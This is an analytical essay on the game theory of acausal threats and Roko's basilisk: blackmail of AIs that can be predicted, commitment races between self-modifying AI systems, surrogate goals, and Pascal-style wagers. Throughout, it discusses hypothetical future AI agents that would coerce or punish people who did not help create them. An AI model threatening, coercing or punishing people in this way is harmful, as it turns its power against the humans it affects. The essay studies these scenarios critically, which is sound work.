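The game has two equilibria in which each player sticks to one of these policies. In the first, Alice yields and Bob threatens. Alice would go from −2 to −10 by refusing, and Bob would go from 5 to 0 by dropping the threat. In the second, Alice never yields and Bob doesn't threaten. Bob would lose 1 by threatening, and Alice gets 0 with either policy.

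If Bob's policy is fixed, Alice has no reason to adopt a rule of never yielding. Yielding is better for her if he threatens and makes no difference if he doesn't, so yielding weakly dominates refusing.

But suppose Bob predicts Alice's policy before he chooses his own. Refusing is then the better policy for Alice, because Bob threatens her only if he expects her to yield. She gets −2 if he threatens her and she yields, and 0 if he leaves her alone.

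Coming first can help Alice because she can announce her policy while Bob's designers are still at work, and the announcement can influence them by ordinary causal means. Even a causal decision theorist would then want such a policy, though she would need a way to stick to it if the designers threatened her anyway.

### How often Bob can be wrong

Suppose Bob always recognises people who yield, but with probability *e* he wrongly expects a refuser to yield and threatens her. Alice then loses 10*e* on average if she refuses and 2 if she yields, so refusing is better if *e* is below 0.2. If Bob is equally likely to mistake a yielder for a refuser, Alice loses only 2(1 − *e*) on average by yielding, so refusing is better only if *e* is below 1/6.

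Some Bobs might threaten Alice whatever they expected her to do, perhaps because of a faulty design. Her policy has no effect on them, so they count towards *e*. If 5% of Bobs are like this and the rest predict her perfectly, she loses 0.5 on average by refusing, which is better than losing 2. She might do better by yielding only to the 5%. But if the other Bobs learned of this exception, they would have a reason to make themselves equally insensitive to her policy.

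If Bob cannot tell people apart, he gains by threatening everyone when fewer than five in six would refuse. A lone refuser among people who yield is then threatened anyway and loses 10. If more than five in six would refuse, Bob threatens nobody, and even those who would have yielded are safe. *Factors of extortion scenarios* therefore compares measures against extortion to a public good, which everyone would like to have but each person would prefer others to provide.

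### Blackmail by someone who can read the victim's code

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a hypothetical AI that has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code and can predict exactly how it will respond to a demand. She has written a virus that would crash the market, costing her and the AI at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the AI can stop it. She doesn't want to lose her own money, so she releases the virus only if she is confident that the AI will pay.

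An AI that follows causal decision theory pays once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. She would not have released it if she had foreseen that the AI would refuse. Soares and Fallenstein call this counterfactual blackmail.

Their remedy is to have the AI choose a policy instead of an act. The best policy is to refuse to pay even if the virus is released, because a researcher who predicts this refusal never releases it. The AI acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was seeing the real virus or existed only in the researcher's prediction of how it would respond to one.

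A causal AI can reach the same policy if it thinks about the problem before the researcher gets its code. At that point, it would give something up to bind itself to refuse, because binding itself would change what she finds in the code.

Soares and Fallenstein's second case, retro blackmail, removes this opportunity. The researcher already has the AI's original code but hasn't decided whether to release the virus. The AI can now install a patch that would make it refuse her demand. She knows this and uses the original code to predict whether the AI will install the patch. The AI would clearly do better if it were the kind of AI that installs it.

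A causal AI doesn't install the patch, because doing so can't change the code she already has. If she predicts that it will install the patch, she won't release the virus, whatever it does now. If she predicts that it won't, she will release the virus, and having the patch would raise the AI's loss from $100 million to $150 million. So the patch can't help the AI but can hurt it. If the AI were certain that she had predicted no patch, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the patch.

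Choosing policies solves this problem only if the AI also treats its own choice and the researcher's prediction as outputs of the same algorithm, as functional decision theory does. On that view, if the AI installs the patch, the copy the researcher is studying would have installed it too.

If Bob's designers rely on what Alice says and does now, she can influence them by adopting a policy of refusal. If they rely on a model of her based on older records, and she follows causal decision theory, she would see no point in adopting the policy, even if the model would correctly predict that she had adopted it.

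### Blackmail with news instead of harm

Evidential reasoners face another problem, which Soares and Fallenstein call evidential blackmail. In their example, an AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the AI would pay her $100 million if she asked. She sends the request only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. Her message explains this rule.

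An evidential AI that receives the message pays, even though paying doesn't prevent the scandal. Given the message, there is a scandal if and only if the AI refuses, so it loses $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses.

If the AI would pay, it gets the message whenever there is no scandal, so it pays $100 million 99.6% of the time. The other 0.4% of the time, it gets no message and loses $150 million to the scandal. Its average loss is $100.2 million. If it would refuse, it loses only to the scandal, an average of $0.6 million.

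Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version with a $1,000 demand and a possible $1 million termite infestation. They call it XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", because the letter arrives when exactly one of two statements is true. An evidential decision theorist pays even if she already knows that she will, so perfect self-knowledge doesn't help her.

Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has termites and has received the letter. The causal decision theorist thinks paying would have cost her another $1,000, while the functional decision theorist thinks that if she were someone who pays, she would never have received the letter.

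Strictly speaking, this isn't a threat, because the sender doesn't cause the scandal or the termites. It also requires someone to send messages selectively before the victim chooses, so if Bob doesn't exist yet, someone else would have to do it for him.

### Mechanical blackmail and the break-even error rate

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a threat from a blackmailer who predicts imperfectly. She has information that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if published, and she has written a program to publish it. Once the program is running, she can't stop it, but the victim can by paying her $1,000 within 24 hours. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

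Causal and evidential decision theorists pay, because the program is already running and $1,000 is much less than $1 million. A functional decision theorist compares a policy of paying, under which the blackmailer targets them, with a policy of refusing, under which she targets them only by mistake. If the chance of such a mistake is *e*, refusing loses $1,000,000*e* on average and paying loses $1,000. The two losses are equal when *e* is 0.1%.

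The first error rate in the paper is 0.0009. At that rate, refusing loses $900 on average, so a functional decision theorist refuses, as Yudkowsky and Soares conclude. They then write that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. But refusing would then lose only $110 on average, so by their own rule she should still refuse. The figure is probably a misprint for 0.11%, at which refusing would lose $1,100 on average.

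The break-even rate is always the demand divided by the harm, provided the blackmailer always targets people who would pay.

| Case | Demand | Harm | Refusing is better if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 66.7% |
| Basic game | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1 million | 0.1% |

Bob can make refusal a worse bet by threatening more harm, which is a weakness of the policy. If he could take 10,000 from Alice instead of 10, refusing would be better only if he made fewer than two mistakes in 10,000. Roko imagined a large demand but an enormous punishment, so someone who refuses only for this reason has to be very confident that such an agent wouldn't threaten her by mistake.

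### Whether to refuse when the harm is certain

Suppose the blackmailer does make a mistake, and the program is running. A functional decision theorist still refuses, although she knows that refusing will cost her $1 million and paying would cost only $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this conclusion is odd.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, finds it absurd to refuse every threat. He imagines that you have a secret that would ruin you if it got out, and that a blackmailer will keep it for a single payment of $1. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't discourage anyone else. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. People who refuse rarely receive such demands, but you have already received one, so not being blackmailed "isn't on the table". He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

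In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) states the same complaint as a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain what state the world is in and what each option will bring you, you should choose the option with the highest payoff. If Alice is certain that Bob will punish a refusal, she violates this principle by refusing and getting −10 when she could give in and get −2.

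MacAskill's main example involves a predictor rather than a blackmailer. You must take one of two open boxes. You can see a bomb in the left one, which will burn you to death if you take that box. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. The predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. She left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box, and her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box and burn, because if your decision procedure chose the left box, there would almost certainly be no bomb in it.

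A defender can reply that people disposed to take the left box almost never find a bomb there. If you chose between the two dispositions beforehand, you would be comparing a certain loss of $100 with a one in a trillion trillion chance of death. Most people accept far greater risks to save less money. But MacAskill is asking what to do when you already know the bomb is in the left box, and the calculation doesn't address that.

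The two sides also measure success differently. Schwarz points out that once a demand has arrived, people who pay do better than people who refuse. Refusers may do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer demands, but this depends on their surroundings, since someone might set out to punish functional decision theorists. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that followers of any theory could be punished in this way. They claim an advantage only in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They don't have a satisfactory formal definition of fairness.

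In another of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he thinks his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably never have been born, and he values even a miserable existence. So under functional decision theory, he should have children. A causal decision theorist in his position would remain childless and have a better life.

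These objections are serious, but they matter less for a future Bob than for an ordinary blackmailer. Bob doesn't exist yet, so he can't send Alice a blackmail letter. She doesn't know that he will punish her unless somebody has already fixed his design and shown it to her. Her position is closer to that of someone choosing a policy before any threat arrives. Even a causal decision theorist in that position can favour refusing if her policy will influence Bob.

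### Predictions that do not model the victim

MacAskill also points out that a predictor doesn't need to model your reasoning. If Scots tended to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tended to take two, someone could predict your choice fairly well from where you came from. Functional decision theory seems to treat the link between origin and choice as a mere correlation, like the one in the smoking lesion problem, and recommends taking both boxes.

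The same is true of threats. If Bob expects Alice to yield because most people of her time and country did, he isn't running anything like her decision procedure. He would expect the same whatever she decided, so a functional decision theorist who knew this would yield. A later agent might well have to rely on such statistics, since it may know a lot about past populations and little about any one person's reasoning.

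It may also be unclear whether Bob is modelling Alice's reasoning. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If a minus sign means "positive" in that country, the calculator runs the same algorithm as ours; otherwise, it runs a different one. He argues that no further fact settles which interpretation is right. If so, there may be no fact about whether Bob's model shares Alice's algorithm, and therefore no fact about whether she should refuse under functional decision theory.

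### Refusing out of pride

Schwarz suggests a way to get the benefits of refusal without a new decision theory. Someone with enough pride would rather be ruined than submit to a blackmailer, and a blackmailer who knows this leaves her alone.

For refusing to be worth it in the basic game, Alice would have to value defying Bob at more than 8, because giving in gets her −2 and refusing gets her −10. This pride would change her payoffs, just as a taste for retribution changes Bob's, and Bob or his designers would have to know about it.

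Someone without this much pride could stake her reputation instead. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of a person who publicly announces that she will never give in, so that she would lose credibility if she did. The United States has a public policy of refusing ransom demands from terrorists. Alice's announcement would make her refuse if she would lose more than 8 by breaking her word. This is a lot to stake, but she keeps it if the announcement works.

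### Commitment races

If Alice can avoid threats by binding herself first, Bob can try to bind himself before she does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents can rush to make commitments as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. He worries that this could happen with AI systems that can modify themselves.

Kokotajlo considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care about historical facts, such as whether someone's malicious behaviour created their present options. Such an agent gives in to anyone already committed to punishing her if she refuses, because giving in then has better consequences. Everyone who deals with her therefore has a reason to commit before she does.

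If Alice and Bob both bind themselves, they get (−10, −1). This isn't an equilibrium, because either would have done better by giving way. It can still happen if each underestimates the chance that the other is already bound. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob has already bound himself, and that otherwise he soon will unless she binds herself first. She expects to lose 1 on average if she binds herself and 2 if she doesn't, so she binds herself. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 50% chance that she is already bound. He expects to gain 2 on average by binding himself, so he does too, and they get (−10, −1).

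Bob would do better to wait and see whether Alice has bound herself, if waiting didn't also give her time to do so. He could then threaten her only if she was still free, which would be worth 2.5 to him on average. But if he thinks waiting would raise the chance that she is bound above 60%, he does better to bind himself immediately. He is also more willing than Alice to risk a clash, because he would lose only 1.

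Alice's policy of refusing every threat may not deter Bob, even if she adopts it before he exists. If Bob follows an updateless theory, he might ignore what he has learned about her policy and choose the rule that would have seemed best before he learned it. If he expected most people to yield, he might then threaten even someone he knows will refuse. Alice could similarly choose her policy without considering what Bob is likely to do, so acting earlier doesn't by itself determine who committed first.

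*Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that might favour Alice. An advanced AI may be able to predict people perfectly, including what they have committed to, while they can't see its commitments. If Bob knows that Alice will refuse and that she can't tell whether he is bound, he has little to gain from binding himself.

A waiting period might also prevent some clashes. Each side would announce its commitment, see what the other had announced, and could then withdraw its own before it became binding. This requires both sides to be present, so if Bob doesn't exist yet, only somebody acting for him, such as Carol, could take part.

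### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

A policy of refusing threats also needs a definition of a threat. In the basic game, if Bob threatens Alice, she gets −2 for helping and −10 for refusing. Suppose Bob will instead give her something worth 10 to her if she helps. She then gets 8 for helping and 0 for refusing. Helping is better by 8 in both cases, and the only difference is that both her payoffs are 10 higher in the second.

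*Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion and bargaining have the same payoff structure in this sense. The essay distinguishes them by comparing each outcome with a "default option". A trade makes both sides better off than the default, whereas an extortionist threatens to make the victim worse off than the default unless she gives in. But the essay calls the idea of a default vague. If Alice misjudges the default, she may refuse a good offer and lose 8, or reward a threat she mistook for an offer.

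One possible default is what Bob would do if he maximised his own payoff. In the basic game he would leave Alice alone, so his demand is a threat. But if he would gain 1 by punishing her, his default is to punish. By this definition, offering to spare her in return for help is then a trade, because both do better than under the default. She gets −2 instead of −10, and he gets 5 instead of 1.

If Alice refuses threats but accepts trades, she will help a vengeful Bob. This gives an ordinary Bob a reason to make himself vengeful before she chooses. To prevent this, she would have to judge his offer by the goals he had before he changed them. With a future agent, she would have to decide which of its designers' plans or earlier versions to use as the default.

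People don't always object to demands that fit the definition of extortion. The essay's example is a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. A selfish person would not help by default, so the law threatens to make her worse off unless she does. But most people benefit from such a law, and the essay suggests that this may be why they consider it legitimate. A defender of Roko's agent might likewise describe its punishments as penalties for failing to help humanity in an emergency. Alice could agree that this would be a good law and still object to being its target before anyone had enacted it.

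### Making failed threats less harmful

Even a good policy of refusal leaves Alice exposed to Bob's mistakes. She would reduce the damage by adopting a surrogate goal, which is something she comes to care about so that people will threaten it instead of what she originally valued.

Suppose Alice has an otherwise worthless sculpture and comes to dislike its destruction exactly as much as Bob's original punishment. Suppose too that Bob would lose 1 by destroying it, the same as by punishing her. He then gives up nothing by threatening the sculpture instead. The table shows what happens if he does, measured by Alice's original values.

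| What happens | Original punishment | Threat to the sculpture |
|---|---|---|
| Bob threatens and Alice yields | −2, 5 | −2, 5 |
| Bob threatens and Alice refuses | −10, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Bob does not threaten | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The surrogate goal works only if Alice responds to threats against the sculpture exactly as she would have to the original threat. If she refuses more often because the sculpture is worthless, Bob has a reason to go back to threatening the original punishment. If she yields more often, she gives him more reason to threaten her. A person would find it hard to acquire such a goal, but someone might build it into an AI that negotiates for Alice.

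Bob also needs a reason to switch to threatening the sculpture. If he would lose only 0.9 by destroying it, he would prefer that threat, but making threats would also become slightly more attractive. Alice would then have to refuse about 84.7% of the time to deter him, up from 83.3%.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, study a more general idea called a safe Pareto improvement. Suppose you can choose which of two games other people will play. Each game may have several equilibria, so you may not be able to predict how it will end. They call the choice between equilibria "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". But you may still know enough about how the two games' outcomes correspond to be sure that every player will do at least as well in one game as in the other.

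They suggest two assumptions for making such comparisons. The first is that removing one of a player's strategies makes no difference if another strategy is always strictly better for that player. The second is that people will play two games the same way if the games have the same structure and neither contains such an inferior strategy.

Their example uses Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down but both do badly if neither backs down. One version includes an extra strategy that is always worse than another. By the first assumption, removing it changes nothing. They then double every payoff and add 4, which leaves the structure unchanged, so by the second assumption the players behave as before. With these payoffs, both players do better whichever outcome they would have reached. Someone choosing between the games can therefore pick the improved version without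 predicting whether either player will back down.

The sculpture works in a similar way. If Bob can threaten only the sculpture, and Alice's representative minds its loss as much as the original punishment, the new game has the same structure as the old one. If Bob and the representative play it the same way, then whether the representative yields or refuses, neither Bob nor Alice is worse off, and Alice is 10 better off if a threat fails.

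Oesterheld and Conitzer show that finding safe improvements can be computationally hard if the assumptions about how games correspond are arbitrary. Under a condition that most natural assumptions satisfy, including the two they make, repeatedly applying a few simple rules is enough to find them, and they give an efficient algorithm. These mathematical results don't establish that people or AI systems would play equivalent games in the same way.

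A surrogate goal might influence a later Bob if Alice left a record that he or his designers could trust. It would be less useful against a Bob who wanted retribution, because he might care whether she suffered according to her original values. Destroying a sculpture that she had learned to value only to deflect his threat might not satisfy him.

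## When the later agent may never exist

So far, we have assumed that Bob gets his turn if Alice declines. A real future agent may never exist, in which case nobody carries out its threat. A popular payoff table for Roko's basilisk accounts for this by listing a person's payoffs with and without the AI.

| | Nobody ever builds the AI | Somebody builds the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not know about the AI** | 0 | 1 |
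| **Knows and does not contribute** | 0 | −∞ |
| **Knows and contributes** | −1 | 1 |

Anyone reading the table already knows about the AI, so the choice is between the last two rows. If there is any chance somebody will build it, not contributing has an expected payoff of minus infinity. Contributing loses at most 1, so under the table's payoffs it has the higher expected payoff, however small that chance is.

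*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* (2025), a blog post, does the calculation with finite numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the AI comes to exist, *c* the loss from helping to create it, *R* the reward for helpers and *P* the punishment for people who don't help. The expected payoff is *pR* − *c* from helping and −*pP* from declining, so helping is better if *p*(*R* + *P*) exceeds *c*. In the basic game, *c* is 2, *P* is 10 and there is no reward, so Alice should help if *p* is above 20%.

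Despite its title, the post describes a wager, not a game, because the AI never makes a choice. The post does suggest why an AI might want to punish people. Some military systems are already designed to protect themselves and neutralise threats, and an AI with similar aims could search historical records for people who had opposed or neglected it. But the formula takes the punishment as given, so a homeowner could use the same formula to decide whether to insure against storms.

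### The missing probability

To give Bob a choice, we have to ask what he would do in each case. Suppose that, if he exists, he punishes Alice with probability *a* if she declines and with probability *b* if she helps. Her expected payoff is −10*pa* from declining and −2 − 10*pb* from helping. Let *d* be *a* − *b*, which is how much more likely he is to punish her for declining than for helping. She should help only if

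*p* × *d* × 10 > 2.

The blog post's rule leaves out *d*, in effect assuming it is 1. If Alice thinks Bob has a 50% chance of existing, helping is worthwhile only if *d* is above 40%. If she thinks his chance of existing is 20% or less, no value of *d* is high enough. If Bob would spare her, as in the basic game, *d* is 0 and she should decline even if he is certain to exist.

Alice also needs different evidence for each number. Rapid progress in AI might be a good reason to raise *p*, but it doesn't show that the resulting agent would punish people for declining to help.

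### Agents who would punish helpers

Agents other than Bob might also exist. *Roko's Wager* (Roth, 2022) tells a short story in which the basilisk takes revenge on the people who helped create it, because they brought it into a "world of boredom and pain". This agent makes *d* negative because it punishes helpers and spares everyone else.

Another possibility is a rival AI project. Suppose a second agent, Dan, wants to exist as much as Bob does and resents people who fund Bob. Dan would take 10 from Alice if she helped Bob, and nothing otherwise. The table shows how her choice changes if she thinks Bob has a 30% chance of existing and would be sure to punish a refusal if he did.

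| Chance that Dan exists | Alice's expected payoff from helping Bob | Her expected payoff from declining |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | −3 |
| 10% | −3 | −3 |
| 15% | −3.5 | −3 |
| 30% | −5 | −3 |

So Dan can be much less likely to exist than Bob and still remove Alice's reason to help, because she loses 2 by helping in any case. If Dan's punishment were twice as bad, a 5% chance that he exists would be enough to make her indifferent.

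Alice has no reason to believe either Dan's threat or Bob's, since punishing her would come too late to change her choice. If she assumes, without asking why, that Bob would punish people, she can't dismiss Dan's threat for lack of a motive.

*Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question posted on LessWrong, raises a better objection. It describes an alien who controls a superintelligent AI and simulates people on Earth. The alien will torture many copies of you unless you do what it wants, and you can't tell whether you are one of the copies. The post argues that threats from such aliens may not cancel out, even though you can imagine aliens with any demand, because they would probably share some intermediate goals and their demands would not be random.

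Many agents might want resources, or want to exist sooner, because this would help them achieve almost any other goal. But each would want the resources for itself. If Bob and Dan compete for the same money and researchers, their similar motives lead them to make opposite demands. To get a positive *d*, Alice would need to know which agent is more likely to exist and punish her.

The post also objects that the usual reply leaves you facing torture whatever you do. That does make the reply less comforting, but a punishment Alice can't avoid by helping still gives her no reason to help.

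### Infinite punishments and Pascal's wager

The infinite punishment in the popular table seems to make these estimates unnecessary. Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for believing in God, uses infinity in the same way. Believers gain infinite happiness if God exists and lose something finite if he doesn't. The expected value of believing is therefore infinite as long as God's existence has any positive probability, and Pascal concludes that you should believe, or at least try to.

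The best-known reply is the many-gods objection, which resembles the problem with Dan. Other gods might reward different beliefs, so the same argument supports incompatible religions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Diderot: "An Imam could reason just as well this way". One of these gods might punish those who wager for him and reward those who don't. Martin described such a "perverse master" in 1983, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager*. Duncan writes in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager* that perhaps the most common view of the wager is that this objection is decisive.

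Defenders of the wager try to show that some gods are more probable than others. Jordan suggests dismissing outlandish gods that have no tradition behind them. Lycan and Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect God is the simplest hypothesis. These replies are hard to adapt to Bob, because no tradition favours one future AI over another, and an AI that punishes people who ignored it is not the simplest one we could imagine.

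Opposed threats are also more damaging when the payoffs are infinite. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a Bob who would punish Alice infinitely for declining, and a one in a trillion chance of a Dan who would punish her infinitely for helping. Any nonzero chance of an infinite punishment gives an expected payoff of minus infinity, so both options have the same expected payoff. We can't calculate how much better helping is, because subtracting one infinity from another is undefined. If Dan threatened only a finite punishment, he would make no difference here, though he would matter if Bob's punishment were also finite.

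A similar problem arises without Dan. Duff and Hájek point out that Pascal's argument doesn't favour believing over tossing a coin and believing only if it lands heads, because halving the chance of an infinite reward still leaves an infinite expected value. Even ignoring the wager and having a hamburger has infinite expected value, since there is some chance you will end up believing anyway.

Suppose the punishment is infinite and Alice decides to help, but there is a one in a million chance that she will lose interest or send the money to the wrong account. If Bob would then punish her as a decliner, helping also has an expected payoff of minus infinity, so the table favours it only if she is certain to succeed.

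Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, argue that the many-gods and mixed-strategy objections are formal problems, not substantive ones. They have a point, since it would be very odd to be indifferent between a 99% chance of eternal torture and a 1% chance, even if both have the same infinite value. Schlesinger proposes that when expected values are infinite, you should choose the option with the best chance of the infinite reward. For Alice, this would mean choosing the option with the lowest chance of infinite punishment.

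But this proposal makes Alice's choice depend entirely on the sign of *d*. If helping makes infinite punishment even slightly less likely, she should help, whatever she has to give up, and if helping makes it even slightly more likely, she should decline, even if offered a fortune to help. So even with infinite payoffs, Alice still has to compare Bob with Dan, and she has to get the comparison right however small the difference is.

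Probably no one values a future punishment at minus infinity, either. A person who did would give up everything she owned to reduce its probability from one in a billion to zero. Decision theorists usually assume that preferences are continuous, so a sufficiently small chance of something terrible is worth accepting for some ordinary benefit. Infinite payoffs violate this assumption, although Hájek argues that rationality doesn't require continuity.

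### Pascal's mugging

A very large finite punishment avoids the difficulties with infinity but still raises the problem that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. Eventually he promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, and Pascal hands over the wallet because even a tiny chance of so much happiness seems worth the money.

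In the formula for Alice's choice, a large enough *P* can likewise make up for any positive value of *p* × *d*, however small. If she thinks there is a one in a million chance that declining will lead to punishment and helping will not, she should help if the punishment is worse than 2 million. Someone who reasons like this can lose everything she has to people who name large enough numbers.

One response is to limit how bad an outcome can be. If nothing could be worse for Alice than −1,000, she could ignore any threat for which *p* × *d* was below 0.2%. But any particular limit is hard to justify, and one very close to zero would make her indifferent between disasters that clearly differ in size.

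Another response is to treat more extreme threats as less probable. Suppose Alice thinks *p* × *d* is 1% for a punishment of 10, so she declines. If the punishment were 10,000, she would still decline as long as *p* × *d* was below 0.02%. The probability therefore has to fall at least fifty-fold when the punishment becomes a thousand times worse. A superintelligence might find the larger punishment almost as easy to inflict, so difficulty alone may not justify such a large drop in probability.

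Alice has a stronger reason to resist than Pascal does. Pascal's mugger has made him an offer, which is very weak evidence of what the mugger can do, but nobody has threatened Alice. She learns nothing about Bob by imagining a punishment ten times worse, and she can just as easily imagine Dan punishing helpers ten times more harshly. Raising the stakes on both sides gives her no reason to choose either. The mugging works on her only if she can find real evidence that *d* is positive, and even then it could lead her to give up a great deal because of a very weak clue.

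### When Bob's existence depends on how many people help

Bob's existence may depend on how many people help, so *p* isn't simply a fact for Alice to estimate. Pascal's wager is different because God's existence doesn't depend on how many people believe.

Suppose her help raises the chance that Bob exists from 30% to 31%, and he is certain to punish everyone who declines. Helping still leaves her with −2 instead of an expected −3, but it adds 0.1 to the expected loss of each person who declines. If 1,000 people decline, their expected losses rise by 100 in total, while she gains 1. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* concedes that the argument for helping requires people to be remarkably selfish. Some critics of Pascal similarly object that wagering for God would make you complicit in a plan that condemns honest unbelievers.

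The same post says that belief in the basilisk reinforces itself, because the more people think it is inevitable, the more they help and the more likely it becomes. To test this, suppose that very many people, including Alice, choose at the same time. Bob comes to exist only if at least a share *t* of them help. If he exists, he takes 10 from everyone who declined. We assume for now that he is certain to do so.

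| | Fewer than the required share help | At least the required share help |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice helps** | −2 | −2 |
| **Alice declines** | 0 | −10 |

If everyone else helps, Bob will exist whatever Alice does, so she helps too. If everyone else declines, he won't exist, and helping would only lose her 2. Everyone helping and nobody helping are therefore both equilibria. Each person gets −2 in the first and 0 in the second, so they would all prefer the second. The blog post is right that belief in the basilisk can sustain itself, but disbelief can sustain itself too.

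This assumes that no single person's choice determines whether Bob exists. If there were 100 people and Bob needed help from all of them, any one of them could prevent his existence by declining and get 0 instead of −2, so universal help would not be an equilibrium. If he needed only 70, universal help would be an equilibrium, because the other 99 would still bring him into existence and the person who declined would lose 10.

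### How slight uncertainty selects an equilibrium

We can't tell from the two equilibria what people will do. An answer comes from the theory of global games, in which each player has slightly different information about the situation. Carlsson and van Damme first studied these games in 1993, and *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) generalises their results.

Suppose nobody knows *t* exactly. Each person has an estimate with a small random error, and everyone knows how these errors arise. People also think *t* might be 0 or less, so that Bob will exist even if nobody helps, or above 1, so that he can't exist even if everybody does. Whatever others do, helping is better in the first case and declining is better in the second.

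These extreme cases influence everyone else. Someone whose estimate of *t* is just above 0 expects many others to have estimates below 0 and therefore help, so she helps too. Someone with a slightly higher estimate can foresee this and also helps, and so on upwards. The same reasoning works downwards from people who think *t* is above 1 and therefore decline. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, with people helping if their estimates are below it and declining if they are above it.

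To find the cutoff, consider Alice when her estimate is exactly there. The people who help are those whose estimates are lower than hers. She has no idea whether her own estimate is high or low compared with other people's, so she should think every share of helpers from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that the share is at least *t* is therefore 1 − *t*. Declining costs her 10(1 − *t*) on average and helping costs her 2. These are equal when

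*t* = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

So they help if Bob needs less than 80% of people, and decline if he needs more. For example, if he needs 70%, Alice acts as if there were a 30% chance that enough others will help, which makes declining worth −3. If he needs 90%, she acts as if the chance were 10%, which makes declining worth −1.

Morris and Shin prove that this cutoff is the only one possible when the errors are very small, under conditions that this game meets. The main condition is that a person's reason to help never weakens as more people help. They also show that someone who assumed every share of helpers was equally likely, and chose the best action on that assumption, would make the same choice without working through the whole chain of reasoning.

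People create Bob even when he needs the help of nearly 80% of them, though all of them would be better off if nobody helped. Morris and Shin draw a similar conclusion about bank runs, in which depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to, even though they would all do better to leave it in. If the punishment were harsher, with Bob taking 100 from each person who declined to help, the cutoff would rise from nearly 80% to 98%.

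People might escape by talking to each other. Morris and Shin consider two investors who can compare their information before choosing, and find that honesty can lead them to the best outcome if neither has a reason to mislead the other. In our game, someone who intends to help gets −2 whatever others do, so she has nothing to gain by misleading them. But if life under Bob would also be worse for helpers, even people who intended to help would want to persuade others not to. They might then exaggerate how many people Bob needs, so others couldn't trust what they said.

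Public information can also bring back both equilibria. In their slides *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) report the criticism that the single prediction depends on how precise people's private information is compared with what they all know publicly. If a reliable newspaper published the value of *t*, everyone would know it and know that others knew it. They could then all help or all decline, as in the original game.

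Uncertainty about the reliability of the information has a different effect. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) shows that when players don't know how reliable their information is, more of them choose an action whose payoff is constant. In our game, that action is helping, which always gives −2. So vague information about Bob could make people more willing to help him, though we might expect them to ignore him. But if Dan might punish them for helping, neither action has a constant payoff, so the result no longer applies.

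### If Bob might not punish anyone

So far we have assumed that Bob was certain to punish people who declined. Without that assumption, we have to include *d* in the calculation again. A person at the cutoff expects to lose 10 × *d* × (1 − *t*) more to punishment by declining than by helping, so people help only if *t* is below 1 − 0.2/*d*.

| How much more likely Bob is to punish decliners than helpers, if he exists | People help if the share he needs is below |
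|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 20% or less | Never |

The last row includes the ordinary Bob from the basic game, who would spare everyone. Declining to help then gives each person a payoff of 0 whether or not Bob exists, so nobody helps, whatever they expect others to do.

The result therefore makes an already credible threat more powerful but can't make an empty one credible. It might still explain how people could help Bob by mistake. If they all wrongly believed that he was vengeful, they would help him and he would have nobody to punish, so they would never find out that they were wrong.

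### Regimes that punish people who stood aside

Revolutions are the closest real-world case. A new regime comes to power only if enough people support it, and it may then punish those who did not. *The paradox of revolution* (Tullock, 1971) is the classic account of why individuals would join one. According to Econlib, an economics website, Tullock argued that each participant stands to lose a lot personally but receives only a small share of the general benefit. One person also makes little difference to whether the revolution succeeds. People therefore join only if they expect something that depends on their own participation, such as a job in the new government.

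Like the promise of a job, the threat of punishment for standing aside can lead people to join a revolution, even one that nobody wants. If one person's choice hardly affects the outcome, a selfish person ignores whether the new regime would be good or bad and considers only what will happen to her. The people who help Bob in the many-person game are in this position.

Existing rulers make the opposite threat. Econlib notes Tullock's point that a ruthless government can punish people who take part in a revolution. People deciding whether to join are therefore in the same position as Alice when both Bob and Dan might exist. They have to guess which side will win and whom it will punish.

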